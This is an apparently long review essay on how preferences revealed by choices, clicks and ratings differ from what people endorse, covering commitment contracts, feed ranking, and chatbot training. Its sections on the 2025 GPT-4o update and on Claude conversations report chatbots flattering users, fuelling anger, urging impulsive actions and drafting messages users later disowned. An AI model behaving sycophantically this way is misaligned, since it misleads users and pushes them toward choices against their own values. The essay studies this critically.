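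The offer still helped smokers quit. A year after making it, the bank gave surprise tests to everyone it could find, with no money depending on the result. About 9 to 15% of smokers would have passed without the offer, and those who received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. Bank staff also visited most of these clients every week to collect deposits, so J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* cautions that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money rather than the visits. Some smokers may have quit to avoid disappointing the collector, which would make this partly another experiment on social pressure.

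Of the 89% who declined the contract, 72% had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives. They may have doubted that they could pass the test, or needed to keep the money within reach. The people who signed were more likely than the others to avoid places that made them want to smoke (66% against 51%), so the contract mainly attracted people who already planned around their cravings. Refusing a commitment is therefore very weak evidence that someone has no inner conflict, although paying for one is evidence that they do.

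### People who accept opposite contracts

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment*, cast serious doubt on whether even accepting a commitment is good evidence. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym a minimum number of times over the next four weeks. Nobody could gain money by choosing the condition, but 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. On the usual reasoning, those who accepted knew they had trouble getting themselves to exercise.

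But the researchers also offered people $80 for going to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27 to 34% accepted. Nearly half of those who took a contract to go more often also took the one to go less often at the same threshold. Someone who agrees to forfeit $80 if she goes fewer than 12 times, and also to forfeit $80 if she goes 12 times or more, can't be using both contracts to control herself.

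Carrera and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Few participants failed the attention checks. Participants had not misread "fewer" as "more", because the more often they expected to go, the less likely they thought they were to meet the condition for going less. The result also did not depend on people who would have met the condition anyway. The most likely explanation is that some people misjudge unfamiliar offers, and others like to say yes or assume that a researcher must be offering something worthwhile.

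Such errors inflate the demand for anything that few people want. Suppose only 5% of people would benefit from a contract, and everyone picks the wrong option one time in ten. Then 4.5% of people choose it correctly and 9.5% choose it by mistake, so 14% accept it and most of them shouldn't have. Charging for the contract may deter many of those who would choose it by mistake. In an experiment that Schilbach cites, 59% of students accepted a restriction on their future work when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents.

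Carrera and colleagues propose a different measure, the behaviour change premium. Suppose a woman expects to visit the gym 8 times without any payment and 9 times if she receives $1 a visit. She would collect $8 for visits she was going to make anyway. The dollar for the ninth visit is worth only about 50 cents to her, because part of it makes up for the trouble of going. If she is content with how often she goes, the offer is therefore worth about $8.50 to her. If she would give up $10 for it, the extra $1.50 is the premium, the amount she would pay to get herself to the gym once more.

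People can overvalue or undervalue such an offer, so their errors tend to cancel out in the average. Members would pay a premium of about $1.78 for each extra visit, so on average they wanted to change their behaviour. The premium rose when the researchers showed members their past attendance and told them that earlier participants had overestimated theirs. The same information made members less willing to accept the contracts for going more often, presumably because they realized they might fail and lose the $80. But the premium is too noisy to use for one person. About a third of the individual estimates were negative, which would mean that those people were paying to exercise less.

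The gym results cast more doubt on the evidence from one-off contracts than on the phone and sobriety studies. Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, and that those who used the limits most also tended to report more trouble controlling their phone use. They also used the bonus valuation method that Carrera and colleagues recommend, and found even larger self-control problems. Schilbach's drivers made their choice three times over two weeks, and slightly more of them chose the incentives over time. If they had chosen the incentives out of confusion, they should have learned to stop. Still, neither study offered people a contract to scroll more or drink more, so nobody knows how many would have accepted one.

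### Whose preference counts, morning or evening?

Suppose the best possible evidence shows that Tom pays every morning to lock the feed and would pay every evening to unlock it. An assistant trying to help him can't satisfy both wishes, and calling the evening wish a self-control problem already assumes that the morning wish should prevail.

There are good reasons to side with Tom's morning preference. In the morning he has no feed in front of him and can consider the whole week rather than the next ten minutes. He may also prefer the call at all times except Thursday evening, since on Monday he wants to phone his friend on Thursday, and on Friday he wishes he had. Brown would add that a person's second-order desires make up who he really is, even when he fails to act on them. On that view, Tom could give in every night for years and the habit would still not express who he is.

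But Tom knows things in the evening that he could not have known at breakfast, such as that he has had a miserable day or that his friend tends to talk for two hours. It is also easier to plan the call in the morning than to make it in the evening, when he is more tired. Plans can be unrealistic as well. The gym members expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks without any payment, but went 7.2 times. A plan that nobody could keep may reflect how people like to see themselves more than what they value.

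Pressure may also affect the plan rather than the later decision to break it, as when the dieter chose the vegetarian restaurant out of shame. A woman anxious about her job might block all calls for a weekend to finish a report, then unblock them on Saturday because her brother is in trouble. Few people would say that the block expressed her values and that answering her brother was a lapse. An experimenter who saw only that she paid for the block and then tried to get round it would find the same pattern as Tom's.

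Carrera and colleagues explicitly use the planner's preferences as their standard when they calculate who gains from the contracts. Even by that standard, the average person who accepted the 12-visit contract was $18.69 worse off, largely because so many people forfeited the money. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that Bernheim and Rangel, among others, have challenged the standard.

It seems reasonable to give the earlier preference more weight when the only change is that the temptation is now within reach, and less when the person has learned something new. But many changes are hard to classify. Tom's tiredness might be a good reason to put off a long conversation, or it might be the state in which he always does what he later regrets. Deciding which it is means making a normative assumption.

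The waits in Phone Dashboard are a compromise. If Tom has to wait 20 minutes for more time on the feed, a passing urge may fade, but a good reason to use it will probably remain. Allcott and colleagues left comparing different waits to later work, so this idea is plausible but not established.

### Whether people stand by the restriction afterwards

Another way to settle the dispute is to ask people again after they have lived with a restriction. After three weeks with the phone limits, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them for three more weeks, and only about 4% switched them off permanently. They also reported a smaller gap between their actual and ideal phone use, and were more likely than the comparison group to say that their phones made their lives better.

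However, participants often overrode their limits. Following them strictly would have cut their original use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by only 22, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. Yet they left the limits in place for months. Many may have wanted something looser than the limits they set, such as a reminder they could ignore for a good reason.

At the end of the sobriety experiment, Schilbach offered all the drivers a choice between incentives and flat payments. Those who had already had the incentives were more likely to choose them, by about 14 percentage points when the alternative was 150 rupees, though the estimate is imprecise. Drivers with more alcohol in their blood when they chose were less likely to want the incentives. Drink may have clouded their judgement, or, as Schilbach notes, the incentives may have worked better for men who could manage to arrive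 sober.

For the smokers, the lasting effect on quitting is encouraging, but it does not show that the two-thirds who lost their savings were glad they had signed. Some of them told the bank they had spent less on cigarettes even though they failed to quit.

Later approval is better evidence than the first decision to sign up, because by then people know what the restriction is like. But the restriction may have changed what they want, as in Elster's adaptive preferences. Participants who earned the phone bonus used the apps less even after the money stopped, and someone who has lost the habit of scrolling will find it easier to approve of a limit on it.

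### Limits on chatbots

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI developers and researchers have neglected the risk of addiction to chatbots, meaning attachment to them and dependence on them. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with harm to people's thinking or mental health. They want developers to encourage people to rely on chatbots less. Since they see no economic reason for companies to do this, they also call for information campaigns and regulation.

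A developer who adopted this proposal would have to decide which users to discourage, and hours of use would be a poor guide. One woman might spend three hours a day with a chatbot because she is writing software, and another because she has stopped seeing her friends. A single time limit would also be cruder for a chatbot than for a video app, because the same person may use a chatbot both for a tax return and for company. The developer could at least start from users' own view of their habits by letting them set a separate limit for each use, with changes taking effect the next day, and check months later whether they had kept those limits.

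## What AI systems learn from clicks and approval

Developers train recommender systems mostly on clicks and viewing time, and they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers. They rarely have information about how users regard their own habits, such as the separate time limits a user might set for using a chatbot for work and for companionship.

### From a twelve-second view to a ranking

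Brown describes how a social media feed chooses what to show, following a 2022 account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Software first removes posts that break the platform's rules and narrows the rest, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. It then scores each of the 500 and adjusts the order, for example so that one person's posts don't fill the screen. A simplified formula for the score is

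Value = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

where P means an estimated probability. Suppose the software could show Tom either a friend's holiday photos or an angry political clip. With invented estimates, and viewing time in minutes, the scores come out like this:

| | Holiday photos | Political clip |
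|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a share | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Expected viewing time | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it is clickbait | 0 | 0.10 |
| Score | 1.35 | 2.00 |

The clip ranks above the photos because Tom will probably watch it for longer and is more likely to share it, although he is three times as likely to press "like" on the photos. The last three terms of the formula lower the score of poor content, so platforms don't rank purely by engagement. But the photos would rank first only if the estimated chance that the clip is clickbait exceeded about 17%. Somebody also has to choose the weights, and Tom's behaviour doesn't show that a share should count for ten times as much as a like.

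The estimates come largely from how similar users have treated similar posts, so they depend on what each of those people's actions meant. Brown imagines skipping one video, x, and then stopping at another, y, for twelve seconds. He gives six possible explanations:

1. He enjoys videos like y and wants more of them.
2. The video caught his eye, but he has no preference between the two kinds.
3. It caught his eye, but he thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather see ones like x.
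4. It caught his eye, but he thinks both kinds are a waste of time and would rather see something else.
5. He wasn't watching at all, because his spouse was talking to him.
6. He watched it because he hated it, and he doesn't want any more.

A system that has only the viewing time will treat these cases alike and recommend more videos like y, but Brown wants more of them only in the first case.

More data would help with some of the other problems. Conversations with a spouse interrupt good and bad videos equally, so their effect should average out over hundreds of views. A button for rejecting a video would identify some of the people who watch things they hate. But a person who always gets drawn in by videos he considers a waste of time will leave the same long viewing history as a person who loves them.

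Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that these errors mostly favour quick emotional reactions over considered judgements. Quick reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. If engineers reward a system for accurate predictions, it will learn these reactions best. What it learns then affects what people see, and their responses become the next round of training data. The argument is plausible and fits the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which engagement can rise while users benefit less. But Lerman's is a position paper and doesn't measure the size of this bias.

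### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American users of Twitter (now X) about tweets that its algorithm had picked for them. For their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

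The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone's feed is full of angry posts, the reason may be that she follows angry people. Any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking and not from that choice. The researchers report the differences in standard deviations:

| Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the tweets expressed | +0.47 |
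| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about the other political side | −0.17 |
| How much readers wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| How much readers wanted such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement, so their behaviour favours that ranking. But when Milli and colleagues asked about political tweets, users preferred the ones they would have seen without it. This is good evidence that engagement includes something users don't endorse, though only for politics. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the study does not support the broader complaint that engagement ranking mostly shows people things they don't want.

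The researchers also tested an alternative feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, scored each one 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

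This result doesn't fit the view that quick reactions are tribal and considered ones are fair. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group. People may still endorse favouring their own political side after thinking about it. The same stated preference can also come from different motives. A man who says he doesn't want tweets from the other party may be tired of insults, or he may be avoiding arguments he can't answer.

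The researchers had picked at random among tweets with the same score. In a variation, they picked the least hostile ones instead, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This works because the researchers added their own judgement, that hostility is bad, to what the users had said.

These results come from a small pool of tweets, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of them. Users might welcome polite tweets from the other side if a platform could find enough of them. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. People also tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so even the most recent tweets partly reflect its earlier selections.

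Another drawback of asking people is that they can't report what they haven't noticed about themselves. Brown mentions Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Her viewing and listening may have contained information that a survey would have missed. But users rarely know why they receive a recommendation. Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman who sees so many posts for conservative Muslims that she concludes she must behave like one. She might actually be seeing them because she lives in a London neighbourhood with many Muslim residents.

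### Recommending what people would ideally read

Milli and colleagues could rank only tweets that users had already judged, and users don't want to fill in a survey about every post. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could predict users' answers instead.

They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They also recorded how inclined each person was to read each article now or save it for later. They then used this data to train models to predict both answers for ten of the articles, using only the person's inclinations towards the other 42.

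In the main experiment, 6,488 new people responded to the 42 articles and received a recommendation for one of the remaining ten. It was either the article they would actually most want, according to the models, the one they would ideally most want, or a random one. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for instance, and the actual recommender was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. For 2,504 people the two kinds of recommendation differed, and their answers looked like this (all but the first row are on a seven-point scale):

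| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received ideal recommendations were also willing to pay about 19% more per month for the service. A company that counted only clicks and enjoyment would have chosen the other recommender.

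The models had no data on what participants in the main experiment would ideally read. They inferred it from the participants' inclinations, using patterns from the 898 people who had answered both questions. The same record of inclinations could therefore predict either kind of preference, depending on which answers the researchers had used to train the model. This suggests that behaviour can help to separate the two, although here it required asking the first group what they would ideally want. Saving an article for later may also have helped, because people make that choice in advance.

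In the choice reported in the table's first row, the only alternative to the recommended article was one picked at random from the set of ten, and 60% of those with an ideal recommendation said they would rather have the random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article regardless of their choice, which no platform can require. Because each person got only one article, the experiment can't show whether people would keep returning to a feed that they admired but often skipped.

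It is also unclear what "ideally" measures. Someone may say he would ideally read about pensions because he cares about his family's future, or because he thinks respectable people do. The second motive is a kind of social pressure, and a recommender that learned ideal preferences from people with that motive would pass the pressure on to others.

### The chatbot update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

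In training, OpenAI scores each answer by combining several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, so what the model learns depends on how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

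An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A man asks a chatbot about his plan to leave his job and open a restaurant. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.68. Only the weighting has changed, and most of the ratings behind the second signal might be sensible. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

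The tests before release had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user tests and evaluations than to these impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems like sycophancy even when user tests look good.

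In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but a developer can't measure long-term satisfaction with a button under each answer.

The episode does not isolate the effect of ratings, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. User feedback was also among the signals the company monitored over the weekend before it decided to withdraw the update. Still, in this well-documented case, people approved of a model in tests and the developer concluded within days that the model was bad for them.

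### Approval that comes before the consequences

People often rate an answer before they know what will come of it. Suppose Ruth, the lawyer who would rather paint, asks a chatbot to help her write to her parents. It drafts a furious letter. She feels understood, presses thumbs-up and sends the letter, but regrets it by the evening. The developer has a record of her approval but will learn of her regret only if she returns to the conversation and mentions it.

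Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for patterns like this in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four researchers. They call an interaction disempowering if it leaves a person with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show these outcomes directly, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features that make the outcomes more likely. Examples include a chatbot declaring a user's partner "toxic" or writing a complete break-up message for the user to send.

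Severe potential for distortion was rare. In about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic reports it for beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for actions in 1 in 6,000. Users asked the chatbot what to do or who was right and mostly accepted its answer, usually without the chatbot pressuring them.

The researchers studied how people rated such conversations, using more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some users who had sent messages Claude drafted said things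 like "it wasn't me".

The evidence that people approve at first is firmer than the evidence that they disapprove once they see the results. The later disapproval is partly built into the method, because the researchers often used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The evidence for initial approval has limits too. Users choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

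Waiting for later ratings would not always help either. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether this preference carries over into training. They generated 360 artificial prompts likely to produce disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If the reward model also favoured disempowering answers, choosing from more candidates should have made them more common, but their rate hardly rose or fell. Developers can therefore train a reward model that doesn't just copy users' thumbs-up ratings, though this one did little to discourage disempowering answers either. The software that classified the answers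 was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

People can hand over a decision without having been steered away from their values. The researchers accept that people sometimes defer willingly, and that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to do so. A man who has agonized for weeks over a sofa may be delighted to let a chatbot choose. His thumbs-up looks the same as Ruth's, but unlike her, he will probably still stand by it that evening.

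### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he barely enjoys. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking and wanting separately in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

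The researchers made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal activity directly, which gave them finer control than written instructions would have. The versions ranged from a formal, distant chatbot to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and behaved as if it were building a friendship. The researchers assigned people to versions at random. To measure liking, they asked participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. To measure wanting, they asked each week how sad participants felt when the conversations ended, and at the end of the study how much they wanted AI companionship in future.

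In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Signs of wanting the chatbot persisted. Over the month, people with warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened slightly. They also ended the month about 6 points keener on AI companionship in future. They did not find their chatbot more helpful than other people found theirs, and a month of use had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health.

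Developers who collect ratings after a single conversation will overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. People also liked the moderately warm version best, rather than the warmest one.

The evidence that people became dependent is weaker. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less, but about a quarter would have fallen into that group if liking and wanting had each risen or fallen at random. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference was one in 11 between people who had a warmer version and talked about emotional topics and people who had a colder version and talked about politics.

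Participants had to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they would have come back by choice. The closest measure was an option to spend a little extra time saying goodbye on the last day, which 44% took. People with the moderately warm version were the most likely to take it, but many with the coldest version did too, and on average the warmer and colder versions did not differ. Sadness at an ending is also an uncertain sign of compulsion, since people are often sad to leave a job they have grown tired of. Kirk and colleagues reply that in a good relationship attachment grows along with mutual understanding, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks.

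### A test with bundling built in

In everyday data, nobody knows the true reason for a choice, so it is hard to tell whether an AI system has picked up the right one. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, get round this by inventing users whose choices fit two explanations equally well. One explanation is a value, such as fairness or loyalty to tradition. The other is a surface feature, such as a preference for formal language. They then test which explanation a language model relies on. One item from the legal part of the benchmark works like this:

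1. The researchers pick two values, avoiding harm to others and correcting past errors. They also pick two surface features, adapting to the user and always working the same way.
2. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between AI tools for legal work. Each time, the user picks a tool that avoids harm and adapts over a tool that corrects its errors and always works the same way.
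3. The researchers swap the features. The user now has to choose between a tool that avoids harm but always works the same way and a tool that corrects its errors and adapts.
4. The model predicts the user's choice. If it picks the tool that avoids harm, it has followed the value. If it picks the tool that adapts, it has followed the surface feature.

The benchmark has 400 such combinations of values, features and settings, with ten test questions for each. Its main measure is the share of questions on which a model follows the value. Always following the value would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. The nine models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested, all from 2024 and 2025, averaged 0.30. All nine scored below 0.5, so they followed the surface feature more often than the value. Newer models may behave differently.

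Models scored almost the same whether they had read 5 choices or 40. This is expected, because when the value and the surface feature always go together, more choices add no evidence about which one matters. Telling models to follow the deeper value raised the average score only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often focused on the surface features. Size didn't help either, as the larger model scored lower in three of the five pairs.

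The imaginary user's choices are just as consistent with caring most about having a tool that adapts, so a low score isn't exactly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict that the user will follow the value. The benchmark measures what a model assumes when the data fit either explanation, and most people would probably prefer an assistant that assumed they cared more about harm than about whether a tool adapts.

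It is not known whether people would do better at the same task. Human participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time when the researchers told them which value a user held. But the models also did well when told which values the options expressed, which suggests that the models' difficulty is in working out the value from the choices.

Real choices seldom line up as perfectly as these. Sooner or later, a lawyer will have to choose between a harmless tool that never adapts and a riskier one that does, and an assistant would learn more from that choice than from the forty before it. The assistant could even offer her the choice on purpose. But if she took the harmless tool, the assistant still wouldn't know whether she cared about the people named in the contracts or was afraid that her firm would blame her if something went wrong.

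## Thick models of value and the interviews that test them

An assistant could ask the lawyer why she picked the harmless tool, but a preference ordering can't record her reasons. Edelman and colleagues propose replacing these orderings with thick models of value, which record what a value is about, why a person holds it and how it relates to their other values. If a thick model recorded that Martin, the smoker, wants to protect his daughter, an assistant could suggest keeping the house smoke-free while he tries to quit.

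The word "thick" comes partly from philosophy. "Cruel" is a thick term because it both describes an act and condemns it, whereas "bad" only condemns. The proposal works like a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they choose to say. In a workshop version of the paper, Edelman and colleagues wrote that thick models can "distinguish genuine values from fleeting preferences", but the full paper describes such models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations so far.

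### Why written principles are not enough

A simpler idea is to write values down in ordinary language, as developers already do when they train chatbots to follow principles such as being helpful, harmless and honest. Edelman and colleagues argue that such text gives a model too little to reason with. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. The principle doesn't relate helpfulness to learning or integrity, so the chatbot has to reinterpret it in each new situation. If developers add "be safe" after an accident, the chatbot might start refusing all medical questions.

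Free text is also open to the influences that make choices hard to interpret. Someone who contributes the slogan "Family Values" may be showing loyalty to a political group or expressing a considered view about child welfare. When a user accepts an AI system's suggestion, the text may not show whose idea it was.

These are strong objections to slogans and one-line principles, but a person could also write a page explaining exactly what they mean. Edelman accepts this in *Transcript of EP 325*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast. He says he has nothing against text, but people need a theory of what a value is to know how much to write. The thick model he prefers consists of English phrases, so an AI system still has to interpret it.

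### Four constraints on what counts as a value

Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to narrow what a system may record as a value or as a norm, meaning a shared rule or expectation:

1. **Topic.** A value has to concern something that is part of living well, rather than a means to some further end. Acquiring wealth would not qualify.
2. **Practice.** A community has to follow or accept a norm. A value has to come from dealing with real moral situations, or people have to accept it as a justification for acting.
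3. **Fitness.** A value has to do what values do in human life. On the philosopher David Velleman's account, values are considerations that prove beneficial from many standpoints and at many times, as honesty does.
4. **Improvement.** A value has to improve on another one, for instance by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the listener, which explains when each matters.

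Trying the constraints on Ruth, Paul and Colin gives mixed results:

| Constraint | Ruth's legal career (pressure) | Paul's heroin (addiction) | Colin's dolls (fad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Excluded if she only wants to avoid a quarrel, but not if she thinks a good daughter obeys | Excluded, unless he sees the drug as part of a good life | Probably excluded, as a matter of taste |
| Practice | Not excluded if her community expects children to obey | Excluded, since few people accept a craving as a justification | Excluded, since nobody thinks he ought to buy them |
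| Fitness | Not excluded, since keeping peace with one's family is useful almost everywhere | Excluded | Excluded |
| Improvement | Depends on whether she thinks giving up painting was part of growing up | Excluded | Excluded, since a new craze corrects no error in the last one |

The constraints filter out addiction and fads fairly well but social pressure poorly. Edelman and colleagues hope to exclude pressures that are not properly norms or values, but a family's expectations can be a real norm. Tying norms to what a community accepts may even give those expectations more authority.

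The constraints could also exclude too much. A hermit's love of solitude looks good from very few standpoints, and a summer spent studying beetles may not improve on any earlier value. A system that applied the fitness or improvement constraint strictly might discard both.

### Values as policies of attention

Edelman developed a version of the topic constraint in 2021, starting from the fact that people have to find options before they can choose between them. A man who makes a joke in a meeting has already decided to look out for funny things to say. Edelman calls this an attentional policy and thinks it reveals more about the man than his choice of one joke over another.

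An interviewer can check whether someone really has such a policy. A woman who says she tries to be vulnerable with people should be able to recall recent opportunities, including some she let pass. She should also know when vulnerability is out of place, such as when giving directions to a stranger. Following a policy also takes up limited attention, so someone who is always looking for jokes has less left for how other people feel. This tradeoff partly answers the complaint that people give up nothing when they describe their values, though describing a policy still takes less effort than following one.

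Many policies are only useful. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and an employee chooses her words carefully because her boss fires people who are imprecise. Edelman calls these policies instrumental. A policy is constitutive if the person sees it as part of something they want to be or have, as when someone decides that honesty is part of any good friendship. He identifies values with constitutive policies and suggests several questions for recognizing them:

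- Why is the policy wise? A few reasons that all point to one result, such as keeping a job, suggest that it is instrumental. Many loosely connected reasons suggest that it is constitutive.
- If the policy made no difference to that result, would the person be glad to attend to something else?
- Would the person hand the task to a clone or a machine?
- While following the policy, does the person keep checking whether it is working?

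These questions can separate the two lawyers who accepted the same promotion. The lawyer who dreads her family's reaction would stop looking for promotions if she learned that they would think just as well of her in her old job. She would also gladly send a clone to the distant city, while her ambitious colleague would want to argue the cases herself.

These tests work less well for a lawyer who has absorbed her family's expectations. She might give many reasons for being a dutiful daughter and would never send a clone to her parents' anniversary in her place, so the interviewer would record duty as one of her values. It is unclear whether that would be a mistake, because philosophers disagree about whether a want that began as pressure can become a person's own.

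The questions about clones and attention would make compulsive habits look like values. Paul would not want a clone to take heroin for him, and Tom would not ask a machine to watch his feed while he did something else. Both may also be completely absorbed in these habits. An interviewer would have to rely on what Paul and Tom say about their reasons. Edelman reports that the answers almost always agree, but he gives no figures.

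### What Janet was looking for

Edelman uses these questions to interpret the case of Janet, who took a soul-crushing job to feed her children. Janet also mentions guilt, the risk that the authorities might take her children away, and her belief in taking responsibility for her family. Her explanation contains both pressure and a value, so asking her why she took the job is not enough to determine which one guided her.

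The interviewer first checks that taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for Janet, then asks what other options she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have considered a wide variety of options, perhaps including moving in with her sister or training for better work. If she was looking for any job that would feed the children, her list should be narrower. Edelman would count her choice as expressing her values only in the first case. In the second, he suggests asking whether she wishes her situation had been different.

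The list of options is useful evidence that an employment record does not contain. But poverty can shorten the list, whatever a person values. A mother whose rent is due on Friday may care deeply about responsibility but have time to consider only two jobs. Edelman's rule might then discard her choice but count that of a richer woman with the same values and more time to search. Janet may also misremember her search in a way that makes her look better.

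Edelman concedes that his method needs more introspection and eloquence than recording choices does, and that its results are much harder to verify. He hoped that hundreds of interviews would show how to automate the process. The appendix for a sample interview in his draft contains only the words "to be done".

### Interviews with 500 Americans

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a fuller test with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework behave properly. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

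The process, Moral Graph Elicitation, works like this:

1. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider when it answers the question.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the participant attends to in similar choices. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good the rule protects, or ask for a personal story or a role model.
3. The chatbot checks that the policies are constitutive and turns them into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes.
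4. Software compares the card with those of other participants. If two seem to express the same value, both people share one card.
5. GPT-4 writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
6. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation in which it applies.

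Here, one value is "wiser" than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in a given situation. On the parenting question, participants agreed that moving from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain, because both are ways to a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity is the better one. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which is a different good.

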